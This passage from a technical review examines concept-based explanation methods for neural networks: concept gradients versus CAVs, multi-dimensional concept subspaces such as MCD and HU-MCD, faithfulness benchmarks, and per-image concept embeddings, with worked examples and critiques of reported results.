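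A larger predictor did not help much either. Bai and colleagues duplicated blocks of ResNet-50 up to four times, and concept accuracy stayed at about 79%. At the last block, agreement with labels fell slightly for single images but rose from 0.827 to 0.857 for whole species. They conclude that the extra capacity brings no benefit, although the increase for species does not fit that conclusion.

### A test with known answers

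The preprint includes a synthetic test in which the true derivatives are known. The inputs x₀ and x₁ range from −1.65 to 1.65, the concepts are c₀ = sin(0.54x₀) and c₁ = sin(0.92x₁), and the target is y = 0.36c₀ + 0.23c₁. The correct concept gradients are therefore 0.36 and 0.23 at every point.

Bai and colleagues trained one network with four hidden layers to predict y and two more networks to predict the concepts. They also computed CAVs in the first three hidden layers of the network that predicts y. The mean squared error of the estimated derivatives was 0.0036 for concept gradients and 0.035 for the best CAV.

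This tests concepts with a curved scale, not linear separability. Over the tested range, the arguments of the two sines reach only 0.89 and 1.52, and a sine rises until 1.57. Both concepts therefore keep increasing with their inputs, so a flat boundary can separate high amounts from low ones.

The CAVs also had a disadvantage unrelated to curvature, because their sensitivities measure the change in output per unit of distance in the layer, whereas the correct answers are changes per unit of the concept. In a calculation on the raw inputs, assuming they are spread evenly and the model is exact, a linear predictor for each concept has a mean squared error of about 0.025 with the CAV's scaling and 0.005 with the concept gradient's. Most of the tenfold improvement could therefore come from the scaling rather than from the nonlinear predictor. The published version leaves this test out.

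### Results on bird species

The main experiment uses the CUB bird images, with 112 visible attributes as the concepts, and three image classifiers (Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG16). Bai and colleagues rank the concepts by their concept gradients and measure recall@30, the share of a bird's human-labelled concepts that appear among the first 30. A random ranking would score about 30/112, or 0.27.

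For whole species, they rank concepts by the share of images with a positive concept gradient, the counterpart of the TCAV score.

| Network | 2022: CAV | 2022: CG | 2023, single images: CAV | 2023, single images: CG | 2023, species: CAV | 2023, species: CG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
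| VGG16 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

Concept gradients do better in every comparison, but the size of the gain depends on the version of the paper. The preprint's introduction gives a gain of 6% for the best result and 30% for the average over layers, but in its table the best results differ by 25 points. The published introduction gives gains of 7.9 points for single images and 21.7 for species, which match the averages in the published tables.

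The later figures are safer to cite. The preprint reports 30 to 40 labelled concepts per bird. A bird with 40 could score at most 0.75 on a list of 30, so an average of 0.98 is possible only if nearly every bird has about 30. The published version also defines recall oddly, dividing by the length of the list rather than the number of labelled concepts. Its figures can't come from that definition, because a bird with 40 labelled concepts could score at most 0.8 on a list of 50, and some reported scores for lists of 50 exceed 0.95.

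Bai and colleagues do not explain why the numbers fell, but a change of labels is a likely reason. The preprint gave every bird of a species the same labels, and one of its predictors reached 97% accuracy, compared with 79% in the published experiments.

They attribute the advantage over CAVs to the nonlinear predictors' greater accuracy (79%, compared with 70 to 73% for the linear ones). This is plausible, but the benchmark rewards a method for listing the attributes a bird has, whether or not the network uses them. The comparison that favoured TCAR did the same.

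The preprint also reports results for a 2021 method by Zaeem and Komeili, which is based on how often a predicted concept and a class occur together and does not use gradients. Its recall was 0.55 when concepts were treated as necessary for a class and 0.10 when they were treated as sufficient. The low recall for sufficiency is unsurprising, because no single attribute is enough to identify a species.

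Joint attribution did poorly on the birds. In the preprint, its recall was 0.31, close to the 0.27 of a random ranking, while separate attribution scored 0.98 with the same network. In the published version, joint attribution scored 0.35 for single images and 0.41 for species, compared with 0.61 and 0.78 for separate attribution. With 112 overlapping attributes, many joint scores probably resemble the −9 in the example above. A concept that adds little beyond the others can get a low or negative score even when the bird has it, which counts as a mistake on the benchmark.

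Bai and colleagues also compared four ways of scaling the dot product and found almost no difference, but some of this agreement was guaranteed. A positive scaling factor never changes a sign, so the scores for species had to be identical. Dividing by the length of ∇l affects all concepts in an image equally, so it can't change their order. Only dividing by the length of ∇c or its square could change the order. Recall for single images was 0.612 with the squared length, 0.610 with the length and 0.601 with no division, which suggests that extreme differences in scale like those in the small network are uncommon here.

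### Dependence on the second network

Every concept gradient depends on both the model and the concept predictor. To see how much the predictor matters, Bai and colleagues paired each model with predictors of different architectures. They computed the gradients with respect to the pixels, because different architectures share no other representation. The table gives recall@30.

| Model | Inception-v3 predictor | ResNet-50 predictor | VGG16 predictor |
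|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| VGG16 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.95 |

A predictor whose architecture matches the classifier's scores 0.31 to 0.35 higher than the best predictor with a different architecture. The starting weights matter almost as much. For Inception-v3, a predictor that started from the bird classifier's weights reached 0.87, while one that started from general ImageNet weights reached 0.58. Their accuracies were much closer, at 97% and 92%. The published version repeats the preprint's figures for both experiments, so these figures are comparable with the 2022 columns of the earlier table but not with the later columns.

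Bai and colleagues interpret these results as a reason to use a copy of the model. The results also mean that two accurate predictors of the same concept can give very different explanations of the same model. A copy may score highly because it has learned to use the concept information that the model uses, or because it still detects the species and infers the attributes from the species. In the second case, its gradient would resemble the class gradient for the wrong reason.

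Even a perfect concept predictor can have a gradient that points in a misleading direction. Suppose the concept adds only to h₁, while an unrelated disturbance adds equally to h₁ and h₂. The best predictor, c = h₁ − h₂, cancels the disturbance and has gradient (1, −1). If the class output is h₁ + 3h₂, adding one unit of the concept raises the output by 1, but the concept gradient is (1 − 3)/2 = −1. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes how the weights of linear classifiers pick up such distractors when they are trained only to separate the classes. Nonlinear predictors trained for accuracy have the same problem.

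A predictor can also find information that the rest of the model can't readily use. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines this in language models by applying the model's own output layer to an intermediate layer's activations, with and without a small nonlinear network that corrects them first. If the correction helps a lot, the intermediate layer contains the answer in a form the output layer can't decode directly, and steering the model at that layer is unlikely to work. This is a reason to compare the effect a concept gradient predicts with the effect of actually changing the representation.

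### The heart-attack data

Bai and colleagues also applied the method to records of 1,700 patients admitted with a heart attack. One network predicts death from 112 measurements and items of medical history. The concepts are 11 complications, which other networks predict from the same inputs. To rank the complications, Bai and colleagues averaged the concept gradients over patients and compared the ranking with statements from the medical literature. The published version adds averaged CAV sensitivities. These are some of the scores:

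| Complication | Concept gradient | CAV sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Another heart attack | 3.47 | 2.55 |
| Chronic heart failure | 3.27 | −1.26 |
| Rupture of the heart muscle | 1.62 | 6.52 |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 0.91 | 1.90 |
| Dressler syndrome | 0.32 | −2.85 |
| Angina after the heart attack | −1.40 | −2.85 |

Chronic heart failure is the best example in favour of concept gradients. Bai and colleagues quote a death rate of about 40% a year for its severe forms from the literature, but its CAV sensitivity is negative. Rupture of the heart muscle favours CAVs, because it is usually fatal according to the quoted source and ranks first by CAV sensitivity but only fourth by concept gradient.

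Over all 11 complications, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.6, and heart failure alone accounts for more than half of the disagreement. That is too little evidence to show which method is better. The quotations also describe how dangerous a complication is for patients, whereas a concept gradient should describe what the network has learned, which could be different with only 1,700 records. Finally, the sizes of the scores depend on the scales of 11 separately defined concept outputs, so even correct gradients would not necessarily rank the complications by danger.

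### Noise, data and cost

Concept gradients require a differentiable model whose internal activations are accessible, which rules out models available only through an interface. They also describe only small changes; for larger ones, Bai and colleagues recommend experiments that intervene on the model.

The formula divides by the squared length of the concept predictor's gradient, so it is least reliable where the predictor is nearly flat. In the stripes example, the concept gradient for the tiger is 1 at the tiger centre, 10 at (0.1, 0.1) and 100 at (0.01, 0.01). At the origin the predictor's gradient is zero and the division is impossible, though the pseudo-inverse is zero by convention. A few points where the predictor is nearly flat could dominate an average over a class. Counting the signs of the concept gradients avoids this but discards the size of the effect.

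The predictor's gradients also vary between training runs. Across five random seeds for Inception-v3, they varied more when fine-tuning began in earlier layers. Bai and colleagues tried to reduce noise by averaging the concept gradient over eight slightly altered copies of each representation. The results hardly changed, apart from a marginal improvement in earlier layers, so Bai and colleagues concluded that the extra computation was not worthwhile. Such averaging smooths out small irregularities in one predictor, but it can't remove differences between predictors that rely on different features.

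Another approach averages over many inputs. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* uses the leading eigenvectors of the Recursive Feature Machine's averaged gradient matrix M as concept vectors. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, this average identifies all the directions that the predicted quantity depends on, even after a single round of fitting. But the average doesn't show which direction applies to which input. In the stripes example, the average over the four centres is the identity matrix, which shows that both dimensions matter equally but not that the concept grows in opposite directions for tigers and zebras.

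A nonlinear predictor needs more data and computation than a CAV. Bai and colleagues warn that it can overfit when examples are scarce. They trained their predictors for up to 200 passes through the data, and the search for a layer repeats the training at each step. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) points out that both TCAV and concept gradients must learn the concept before they can explain anything, and proposes measures that skip this step.

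Recent nonlinear methods use parts of the idea but not the whole formula. *TraNCE* (2025) discovers concepts in image classifiers with a nonlinear method but still scores their importance with derivatives along fixed vectors. *WAQS* (2026) and *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) both use a classifier's gradient to steer language models. The classifier in *WAQS* is quadratic, as is h₁h₂.

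## Concepts as multi-dimensional linear subspaces

A concept gradient can have a different direction for each input, but it still reduces the concept to one number. A concept subspace uses the same directions for every input, but it can have several, and the concept consists of all their linear combinations. Two directions give a plane through the origin, and three give a three-dimensional space.

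A concept may need several directions even if everything after the layer is linear. Suppose a layer represents the colour of an animal's fur along one axis and its length along another. The vectors for short golden fur and long grey fur then point in different directions. The whole plane represents the concept of fur, and each position in the plane corresponds to a kind of fur.

Many single directions could approximate such a plane, but the number needed grows quickly as the allowed error shrinks. If every point on a circle of radius 1 must be within 0.1 of a multiple of one of the directions, each direction covers the points within about 5.7 degrees of its line, so the circle needs 16 directions. For a distance of 0.01, it needs 158. Linear combinations of just two perpendicular directions in the plane match every point exactly.

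Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this. If a concept fills a patch of d dimensions and an explanation may combine at most k directions at a time, with k smaller than d, the number of directions needed grows at least as fast as

(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

as the permitted error ε shrinks. They offer this as one reason why sparse autoencoders often split a single concept among many components. In Mistral-7B, the main components for the months were 12 single directions in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but only two subspaces in a version that gives each component several dimensions. One of these subspaces contained all twelve months as a ring in calendar order. In GPT-2, the new version split families of related concepts less, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

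### How Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery works

Vielhaben and colleagues designed Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD) to find concept subspaces in image classifiers without concept labels. The user chooses a set of images, either from one class or from the whole training set, and the method then takes four steps:

1. **Collect feature vectors.** The last convolutional layer produces a grid with F numbers at each position, and MCD treats the numbers at each position as a separate feature vector φ. This allows a concept to occupy only part of an image.
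2. **Cluster the vectors.** Sparse subspace clustering groups vectors that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace.
3. **Find a basis for each cluster.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the cluster varies most. A rule of thumb from 1971 estimates how many of them to keep, which is the cluster's intrinsic dimension.
4. **Add the remainder.** The orthogonal complement, which contains every direction perpendicular to all the concepts, completes the space.

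The clustering step relies on the fact that a vector in a plane is a combination of two others from that plane. The algorithm writes each feature vector as a combination of as few of the others as possible:

φᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼᵢφⱼ, with rᵢᵢ = 0.

The vectors with nonzero coefficients usually come from the same subspace as φᵢ. The algorithm therefore uses |rᵢⱼ| + |rⱼᵢ| as the similarity of two vectors, then groups the vectors with spectral clustering, a method for dividing networks into groups. It does not use distance directly. For example, (1, 0) and (10, 0) belong together because they lie on the same line through the origin, although (1, 0) is much closer to (0, 1). The more common k-means algorithm groups vectors by distance and could easily separate (1, 0) from (10, 0).

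To explain a new image, MCD splits the feature vector at each position into one part per concept. The length of each part gives a concept activation map, which shows where the concept appears. The part's contribution to the class output gives a relevance map, which shows where the concept raises or lowers that output. People name a concept by looking at its prototypes, the images that activate it most strongly. For one photograph of a police van, Vielhaben and colleagues suggested the names windows/livery, livery, blue lights, building and tyres.

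### A worked decomposition

Let w now stand for the head's weight vector for one class, not for a CAV. Apart from a constant, the class output is φ·w. Suppose the layer has three dimensions and two concepts:

- C₁ contains all combinations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).
- C₂ contains all multiples of (1, 0, 1).

Let φ = (3, 1, 2) and w = (1, 2, 1). The output is then 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. Only C₂ contains vectors with a nonzero third coordinate, so its part of φ must be (2, 0, 2), which leaves (1, 1, 0) for C₁.

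| Concept | Part of φ | Activation (length) | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| C₂ | (2, 0, 2) | 2.83 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

A concept's contribution depends on which other concepts are in the list. If C₂ consisted of the multiples of (0, 0, 1) instead, C₁ would contribute 5 rather than 3, even though C₁, the image and the network stayed the same. The split becomes extreme when C₂ lies almost inside C₁. For example, if C₂ consisted of the multiples of (1, 0, 0.1), C₁ would contribute −15 and C₂ would contribute 22. Joint concept gradients have the same weakness when concepts overlap heavily.

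The split is not always unique when the subspaces are pairwise disjoint, meaning that any two share only the origin, although Vielhaben and colleagues describe it as unique under that assumption. For example, the lines spanned by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are pairwise disjoint, but the vector (1, 1) can be assigned entirely to the third line or split into (1, 0) and (0, 1). If w = (1, 2), the third concept contributes 3 in the first case and nothing in the second.

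A split is unique only if the subspaces are jointly independent, meaning that the dimension of the space they span together equals the sum of their separate dimensions. The three lines fail this condition because their dimensions add up to three but they span only two. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest turning any overlap between two subspaces into a separate concept, but the three lines have no such overlap.

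Their concepts probably meet the stricter condition. In their main experiment, the concepts for a class have a total of about 212 dimensions in a layer with 2,048, and subspaces in general position are independent if their dimensions total no more than the layer's. Checking that the contributions add up to the output would not reveal a violation of the condition, because every possible split adds up to the same output.

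### Completeness and the linear head

The contributions add up exactly because a dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products. Averaging over image positions is also linear, so the relevance maps add up in the same way. If the head squared its result, the output in the example would be 49, but the two concepts would give 9 and 16 on their own. The remaining 24 would depend on both concepts together. Converting outputs to probabilities is also nonlinear, so the contributions add up exactly only for the class logits.

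Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, show that MCD is a special case of a more general result. The contributions are complete if the parts add up to the original representation and the head is linear apart from a constant. They also show that, with a linear head, leaving part of the representation out of an explanation causes an output error of at most |w| times the length of the omitted part. When they tested other concept methods just before the final layer of a ResNet-50, the typical error was about a quarter of this limit.

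Their bound for nonlinear cases is much less useful. In a test with a nonlinear reconstruction, the bound was at least hundreds of times larger than the actual error. For earlier layers, Vielhaben and colleagues suggest approximating the rest of the network with a linear model, but then the contributions add up only approximately.

Because the orthogonal complement counts as a concept, the contributions would add up even if the named concepts covered almost nothing. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also define a completeness score,

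η = 1 − |w⊥|²/|w|²,

where w⊥ is the part of w that lies in the orthogonal complement. In the example the two concepts span the whole space, so the score is 1. With C₁ alone, w⊥ is (0, 0, 1) and the score is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. With C₂ alone it is 0.33. The two scores add up to more than 1 because the concepts are not perpendicular.

This score depends only on the weights, not on the images. If C₁ is the only concept, the score is 0.83 even for an image with φ = (0, 0, 2), whose entire output comes from the complement. A high score also doesn't mean that the explanation is useful. A single concept that points along w always scores 1, but it explains the "zebra" output only in terms of the zebra direction itself.

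### Experiments on ten ImageNet classes

Vielhaben and colleagues tested MCD on ten ImageNet classes, including airliner, golden retriever, zebra and police van. For each class, they added concepts until the completeness score reached 0.5 and compared several ways of finding them. One alternative to MCD was the PCA version of ICE, a 2021 method that uses single perpendicular directions.

The table gives averages over the classes for a ResNet-50 with updated training. The total number of dimensions is the product of the two preceding columns, so it is approximate. The distance between concepts is 0 for aligned subspaces and 1.57 for perpendicular ones.

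| Method | Dimensions per concept | Concepts needed | Total dimensions | Distance between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 44.2 | 4.8 | 212 | 1.19 |
| MCD, made orthogonal | 44.2 | 4.8 | 212 | 1.57 |
| MCD with k-means | 74.7 | 2.7 | 202 | 0.83 |
| ICE with PCA | 1 | 146.7 | 147 | 1.57 |

ICE needs about 30 times as many concepts as MCD, which Vielhaben and colleagues present as evidence that subspaces give more concise explanations. But ICE needs fewer dimensions in total, because each MCD concept spans many dimensions. The factor of 30 also depends on the choice of PCA, which selects directions by how much the activations vary along them, not by their effect on the output. The direction of w alone would reach the same score.

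MCD's score of 0.5 is still well above chance, since a random subspace with 212 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions would score about 0.1 on average.

Vielhaben and colleagues tested whether the network relies on the concepts by removing them from the images one at a time, starting with the most relevant. They assigned each position to its most active concept, erased the concept's region and filled the gap from the surrounding pixels. Accuracy fell faster for MCD than for the k-means version or ACE, a 2019 method that clusters image segments. For the two orthogonal methods, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept. A single concept that covers the whole object would produce the steepest fall, so judging by this test alone, without inspecting the regions, would favor coarse concepts.

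The worked example shows why orthogonality can produce one dominant concept. Making C₂ perpendicular to C₁ turns it into (0, 0, 1), and the contributions change from 3 and 4 to 5 and 2. If C₂ comes first, it contributes 5 and C₁ contributes 2. The concept that comes first is credited with everything the two have in common. In the golden retriever photographs, the orthogonal versions did not separate the dog's head from its fur, whereas the free version did. By contrast, *ConceptBasis* (2026) trains its concept directions to be nearly orthogonal, so that one concept cannot stand in for another. To do this, it adds trained adapters that reshape the representations, whereas MCD leaves them unchanged.

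The results also vary between networks. With five concepts for "beach wagon", the completeness score was 0.89 for the original ResNet-50, 0.84 for a Swin transformer and 0.49 for the ResNet-50 with updated training. Across the ten classes, 30 concepts covered less of the updated network than three concepts covered of the original. Vielhaben and colleagues infer that the updated network has a richer feature space, but they describe its concepts inconsistently, first as broader than those of the original network and then as narrower.

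### Can people recognise the concepts?

Vielhaben and colleagues judged by eye whether the concepts were easy to tell apart. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 41 people. Participants saw an image with one region highlighted and matched it to one of five concepts from the same class, each shown through example images. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words.

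The study compared MCD and ACE with HU-MCD, a new version of MCD that keeps the subspaces but builds them from image segments instead of grid positions. A separate network, the Segment Anything Model, produces the segments.

| Method | Correct matches | Recognisable concepts | Recognisable, with a unique description |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 31% | 50% | 38% |
| ACE | 43% | 46% | 38% |
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 61% |

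Random guessing would give about 20% correct matches, and participants did only slightly better with MCD. They could often recognise an MCD concept on its own, but the concepts within a class looked so similar that they could not tell them apart. Two people's descriptions of the same MCD concept had an average similarity of 0.41, where 1 means identical, which is only slightly higher than the 0.38 for descriptions of different concepts.

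A larger subspace covers more of the class output. Its main drawback is that it also admits more varied image regions, which makes it harder to name. The k-means version of MCD has the largest subspaces and, according to Vielhaben and colleagues, the broadest and least distinct concepts.

ACE's concepts have one dimension each, but people recognised them no more often than MCD's. HU-MCD has multi-dimensional concepts and did best, so much of the difficulty in recognising MCD's concepts probably came from its blocky regions. Neither study varied only the dimension of the concepts, so the size of its effect is unknown.

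Relying on segments also limits what HU-MCD can find. *ConceptScope* (2025), which proposes a rival method based on sparse autoencoders, argues that HU-MCD finds coarse things such as "airplane tail" and "sky" but struggles with colours, subtypes and textures, which include stripes, the standard example of a concept for CAVs.

### A benchmark for faithfulness

Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that removing concepts from an image is a questionable test of faithfulness. It is unclear how to delete one concept without affecting others, and the altered images may be so unusual that the network's response to them means little. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), instead uses the explanation to approximate the network's outputs. For each class, it multiplies the strength of each concept by its stated importance and adds up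 the results. It then compares these sums with the network's actual outputs across all classes, both as logits and as probabilities.

Kumar and Ahuja first checked the measure on explanations of known quality. A perfect explanation, which used the head's own weights, had a probability error of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.862 with random importances and 0.883 when the directions were random too. ICE's own measure still gave a perfect score when the importances were random, because it ignores them.

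They then tested seven methods with five concepts per class. These are some of the results for a ResNet-50 that classifies objects into 101 categories:

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

MCD and HU-MCD did better than every method except the sparse autoencoder. MCD was the most faithful method for a network that predicts facial attributes, with a logit error of 2.83 against 3.16 for the autoencoder. With another object classifier, VGG11, MCD's probability error was 0.738, worse than ICE's 0.616. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

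In their benchmark, Kumar and Ahuja set the orthogonal complement to zero on the grounds that users cannot interpret it, so MCD is no longer exactly complete. MCD's logit error of 2.60 is therefore the average size of the complement's contribution, which its own explanations include in the sum.

The other feature favours MCD. The benchmark gives every basis vector its own importance, and five concepts are five directions in ICE but five subspaces in MCD. If the subspaces had about 44 dimensions each, as in the ImageNet experiment, MCD could use more than 200 numbers per class while ICE used five. Kumar and Ahuja say the subspaces explain more of the network with the same number of concepts, but a user would need all those numbers to reproduce the output. The sparse autoencoder had 505 directions shared by all the classes, but only five could be active at a time.

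Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew, until the gains levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many. Grobrügge and colleagues had found HU-MCD better than or comparable with MCD throughout their own removal test.

### Subspaces fitted to labelled concepts

An analyst with labelled examples can fit a subspace to a chosen concept instead of searching for one. If the concept has several values, such as different professions, logistic regression learns a weight vector for each value. These vectors span a subspace, much as a separate CAV for each profession would.

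Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compare five ways to fit a concept subspace. They measure how accurately a linear classifier can read the concept from the subspace, and from the layer after they remove the subspace. They also test how accurately a classifier can read other concepts in both cases, to see whether the subspace is specific to the chosen concept.

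Logistic regression and the concept-erasure method LEACE each found a subspace of BERT's representations of short biographies from which a classifier could predict gender as well as it could from the whole layer. Removing the LEACE subspace made gender almost impossible to predict, but removing the regression subspace left much of the information in place. A layer can therefore hold the same concept in more than one subspace. Naowarat and colleagues warn that conclusions about a concept's geometry may apply only to the subspace that a particular method finds.

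Some concepts may not fit into a small subspace. In HuBERT, a speech model, several of the five methods tested found subspaces that captured speech sounds but little about the speaker. None found a subspace that captured speaker identity well for new speakers.

MCD's subspaces always pass through the origin, which may be a disadvantage. For six concepts, such as animals and countries, *MAxBench* compared such subspaces with affine ones, which can lie anywhere in the layer's activation space. It moved language models' activations towards points sampled from each representation and scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for relevance, variety, fluency and instruction-following. In Gemma-3-1B, the better of two single-direction methods scored 1.04, while five methods with affine subspaces scored between 1.54 and 1.59.

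Most of that gain did not come from the extra dimensions. Points scattered in all directions around the concept's average already scored 1.39, and the affine methods' scores changed little between one and 16 dimensions. Moving the same subspaces to the origin lowered the scores. In the three other language models, the scattered points did much worse, so the choice of directions mattered more there.

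Unsupervised methods for whole layers are less developed. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides a layer into subspaces without labels. Most of these subspaces are interpretable, but the paper's conclusion lists the coarseness of the division as a limitation.

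## Concepts as clusters or distributions of vectors

An analyst can keep many separate vectors for the same concept and study how they differ, rather than combine them into a single subspace. Mikriukov and colleagues fit one vector to each image, and Zhao and colleagues fit one to each of many random samples of text.

The meaning of the differences between vectors depends on what changed between fits. If each vector comes from a different image, the differences may reflect how the network represents near and distant cars differently. If each comes from a random sample of the same examples, they may only reflect how imprecisely a limited sample determines a vector.

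### One vector for each image

Local concept embeddings require images in which someone has marked the pixels that show the concept. As in MCD, each position in the layer's grid has its own feature vector φ. Mikriukov and colleagues look for a weight vector v that tells the object's positions from the background. They compute v·φ at every position, rescale the result to 100 × 100 points and convert each value z to

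s = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

A value of s above ½ means "object". The weights should make s match the marked mask m, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. To achieve this, the fitting maximises the average over all points of

a·s·m + (1 − a)(1 − s)(1 − m),

where a is the share of the image that is background. (The paper prints this quantity as a loss to minimise, but it rises with agreement.) The weighting gives the object and the background equal influence, however small the object is.

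The fit takes 50 steps, and its result depends on the starting weights because the problem can have several local optima. In one layer of DETR, an object detector, the fit failed completely for 96.6% of the images when every weight started at 1, but for only 1.2% when every weight started at 0. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore start every weight at 0.

They compare the results with Net2Vec, which Fong and Vedaldi introduced in 2018. Net2Vec fits its vector in nearly the same way, but to all the images at once. That vector therefore has to separate every car from every background, while a local vector only has to separate the cars in one image from their surroundings.

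### From vectors to sub-concepts

To find variants of a concept, Mikriukov and colleagues group its local vectors with Ward's method. Each vector starts as its own cluster, and the method repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least to the total squared distance from the cluster centres. For clusters of n₁ and n₂ vectors, the addition is

n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × (distance between the centres)².

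The analyst cuts the resulting tree at some height to obtain a manageable number of clusters. The average vector of each cluster then serves as a concept vector for one variant, and the analyst can use it to mark that variant in new images. Unlike MCD, which clusters the feature vectors themselves, this method clusters the weights of classifiers.

The main experiments used 2,382 photographs from the MS COCO dataset with 3,212 marked regions, covering 19 kinds of people, vehicles and animals. The experiments included six networks: the object detectors DETR and YOLOv5, and the image classifiers MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN.

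The vectors for "car" formed clusters for near, middle-distance and far cars in both detectors, but only for near and middle-distance cars in the four classifiers. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifiers were trained on ImageNet, whose photographs mostly show one large object, and because their deeper layers have a coarse grid. The vectors for "person" grouped by activity, such as tennis, skiing and surfing.

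The clusters are weaker evidence than they may seem. Ward's method always produces a tree, even from a single round cloud of points, and Mikriukov and colleagues chose the cutting height for the cars by hand. They also fitted mixtures of Gaussians, using a statistical criterion to choose the number of components, but they first compressed the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, which can distort the shape of the data.

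### What else the spread contains

A local vector depends on the background as well as the object. Suppose the layer has two dimensions, all cars have the feature vector (5, 1) and all trucks have (5, −1). Some photographs have a background at (0, 2) and others at (0, −2). If we take the difference between object and background as the local vector, we get:

| Object | Background | Local vector |
|---|---|---|
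| Car (5, 1) | (0, 2) | (5, −1) |
| Car (5, 1) | (0, −2) | (5, 3) |
| Truck (5, −1) | (0, 2) | (5, −3) |
| Truck (5, −1) | (0, −2) | (5, 1) |

The two vectors for "car" are 42 degrees apart, although the cars are identical. The car and truck vectors are also interleaved along the second coordinate, even though that coordinate perfectly separates the objects themselves. Overlap between two sets of local vectors therefore doesn't prove that the concepts overlap in the layer, which weakens Mikriukov and colleagues' objection to concept regions.

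They acknowledge that the background influences the vectors and use this influence to search for images. The vector for a cat beside a monitor retrieved other cats near monitors. In DETR's second encoder layer, the five vectors nearest to each query scored 0.73 on average for showing the same concept as the query, where 1 is a perfect score. In the sixth and last encoder layer, the score was 0.39.

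Cars, trucks and buses were hard to tell apart in all six networks, partly because some regions had both a "car" and a "truck" label, and "truck" covered vans, pickups and semi-trailers. A single region with two labels can also bring the measure of separation close to zero, because the measure divides the smallest distance between any two vectors of different concepts by the average distance within a concept.

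Noise in the image also adds to the spread. Mikriukov and colleagues refitted the vectors after altering the photographs and measured the correlation between the old and new vectors. In DETR's second encoder layer, the correlation was 0.97 with faint noise but 0.40 when 1% of the pixels turned black or white. They regard the vectors as robust, but the changes that noise causes don't reflect different kinds of car. Noise may especially affect distant cars, because a car that fills 1% of the image covers only about four positions on a 20 × 20 grid.

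### Comparison with one global vector

Mikriukov and colleagues tested how well each kind of vector marks the object in an image. They scored the overlap between the predicted and true masks with the Jaccard index. The table gives the average scores for the last layer tested in each network.

| Network | Local vector on its own image | Best cluster centre | Net2Vec | Average of all local vectors |
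|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| EfficientNet | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| DETR | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| ViT | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| SWIN | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

The cluster centres scored higher than Net2Vec in three of these layers and lower in the other three. Across all 17 layers tested, they scored higher in 13, including DETR's second encoder layer (0.61 against 0.56).

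This comparison favours the cluster centres, because each image is scored using the centre that best matches its true mask. Someone looking for cars in a new image has no true mask, so they can't choose the centre this way. Taking the best of several vectors would raise the score even if the clusters were arbitrary. A fairer baseline would fit several Net2Vec vectors to random groups of images and take the best of those.

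The first column gives each vector's score on the image it was fitted to, not on new images. Some other vectors did better, although Mikriukov and colleagues describe this column as the highest achievable performance. For animals in the last layer of SWIN, Net2Vec scored 0.66 and the local vectors 0.62. Either the local fits often did not reach the best solution, or the balanced loss led to masks with less overlap. In both cases, some of the spread between local vectors may come from the fitting procedure.

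The average of all local vectors did worse than Net2Vec in every layer. This may be because each local vector does not account for the backgrounds in the other images, so their average is not the vector that works best against all backgrounds.

### The Gaussian Concept Subspace

Mikriukov and colleagues show why resampling a large dataset, though a simpler way to obtain many vectors, can't isolate variants. If 10 of 100 images show a rare variant and an analyst draws 10 images at random, the chance that at least seven show it is less than one in a million. Nearly every classifier is therefore trained on a similar mixture of variants.

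Zhao and colleagues use resampling for a different purpose. Their Gaussian Concept Subspace is meant to describe a concept more robustly than one vector can. It covers 16 concepts, such as "bird", "island" and "tennis tournament", and works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts for the concept.
2. The analyst draws 1,000 of each at random, with replacement, and fits a logistic regression to the language model's representations of them. The weights, scaled to length one, form one "observed" vector.
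3. Repeating the second step 1,000 times gives 1,000 observed vectors.
4. The average of these vectors and the variance of each coordinate define a Gaussian distribution.
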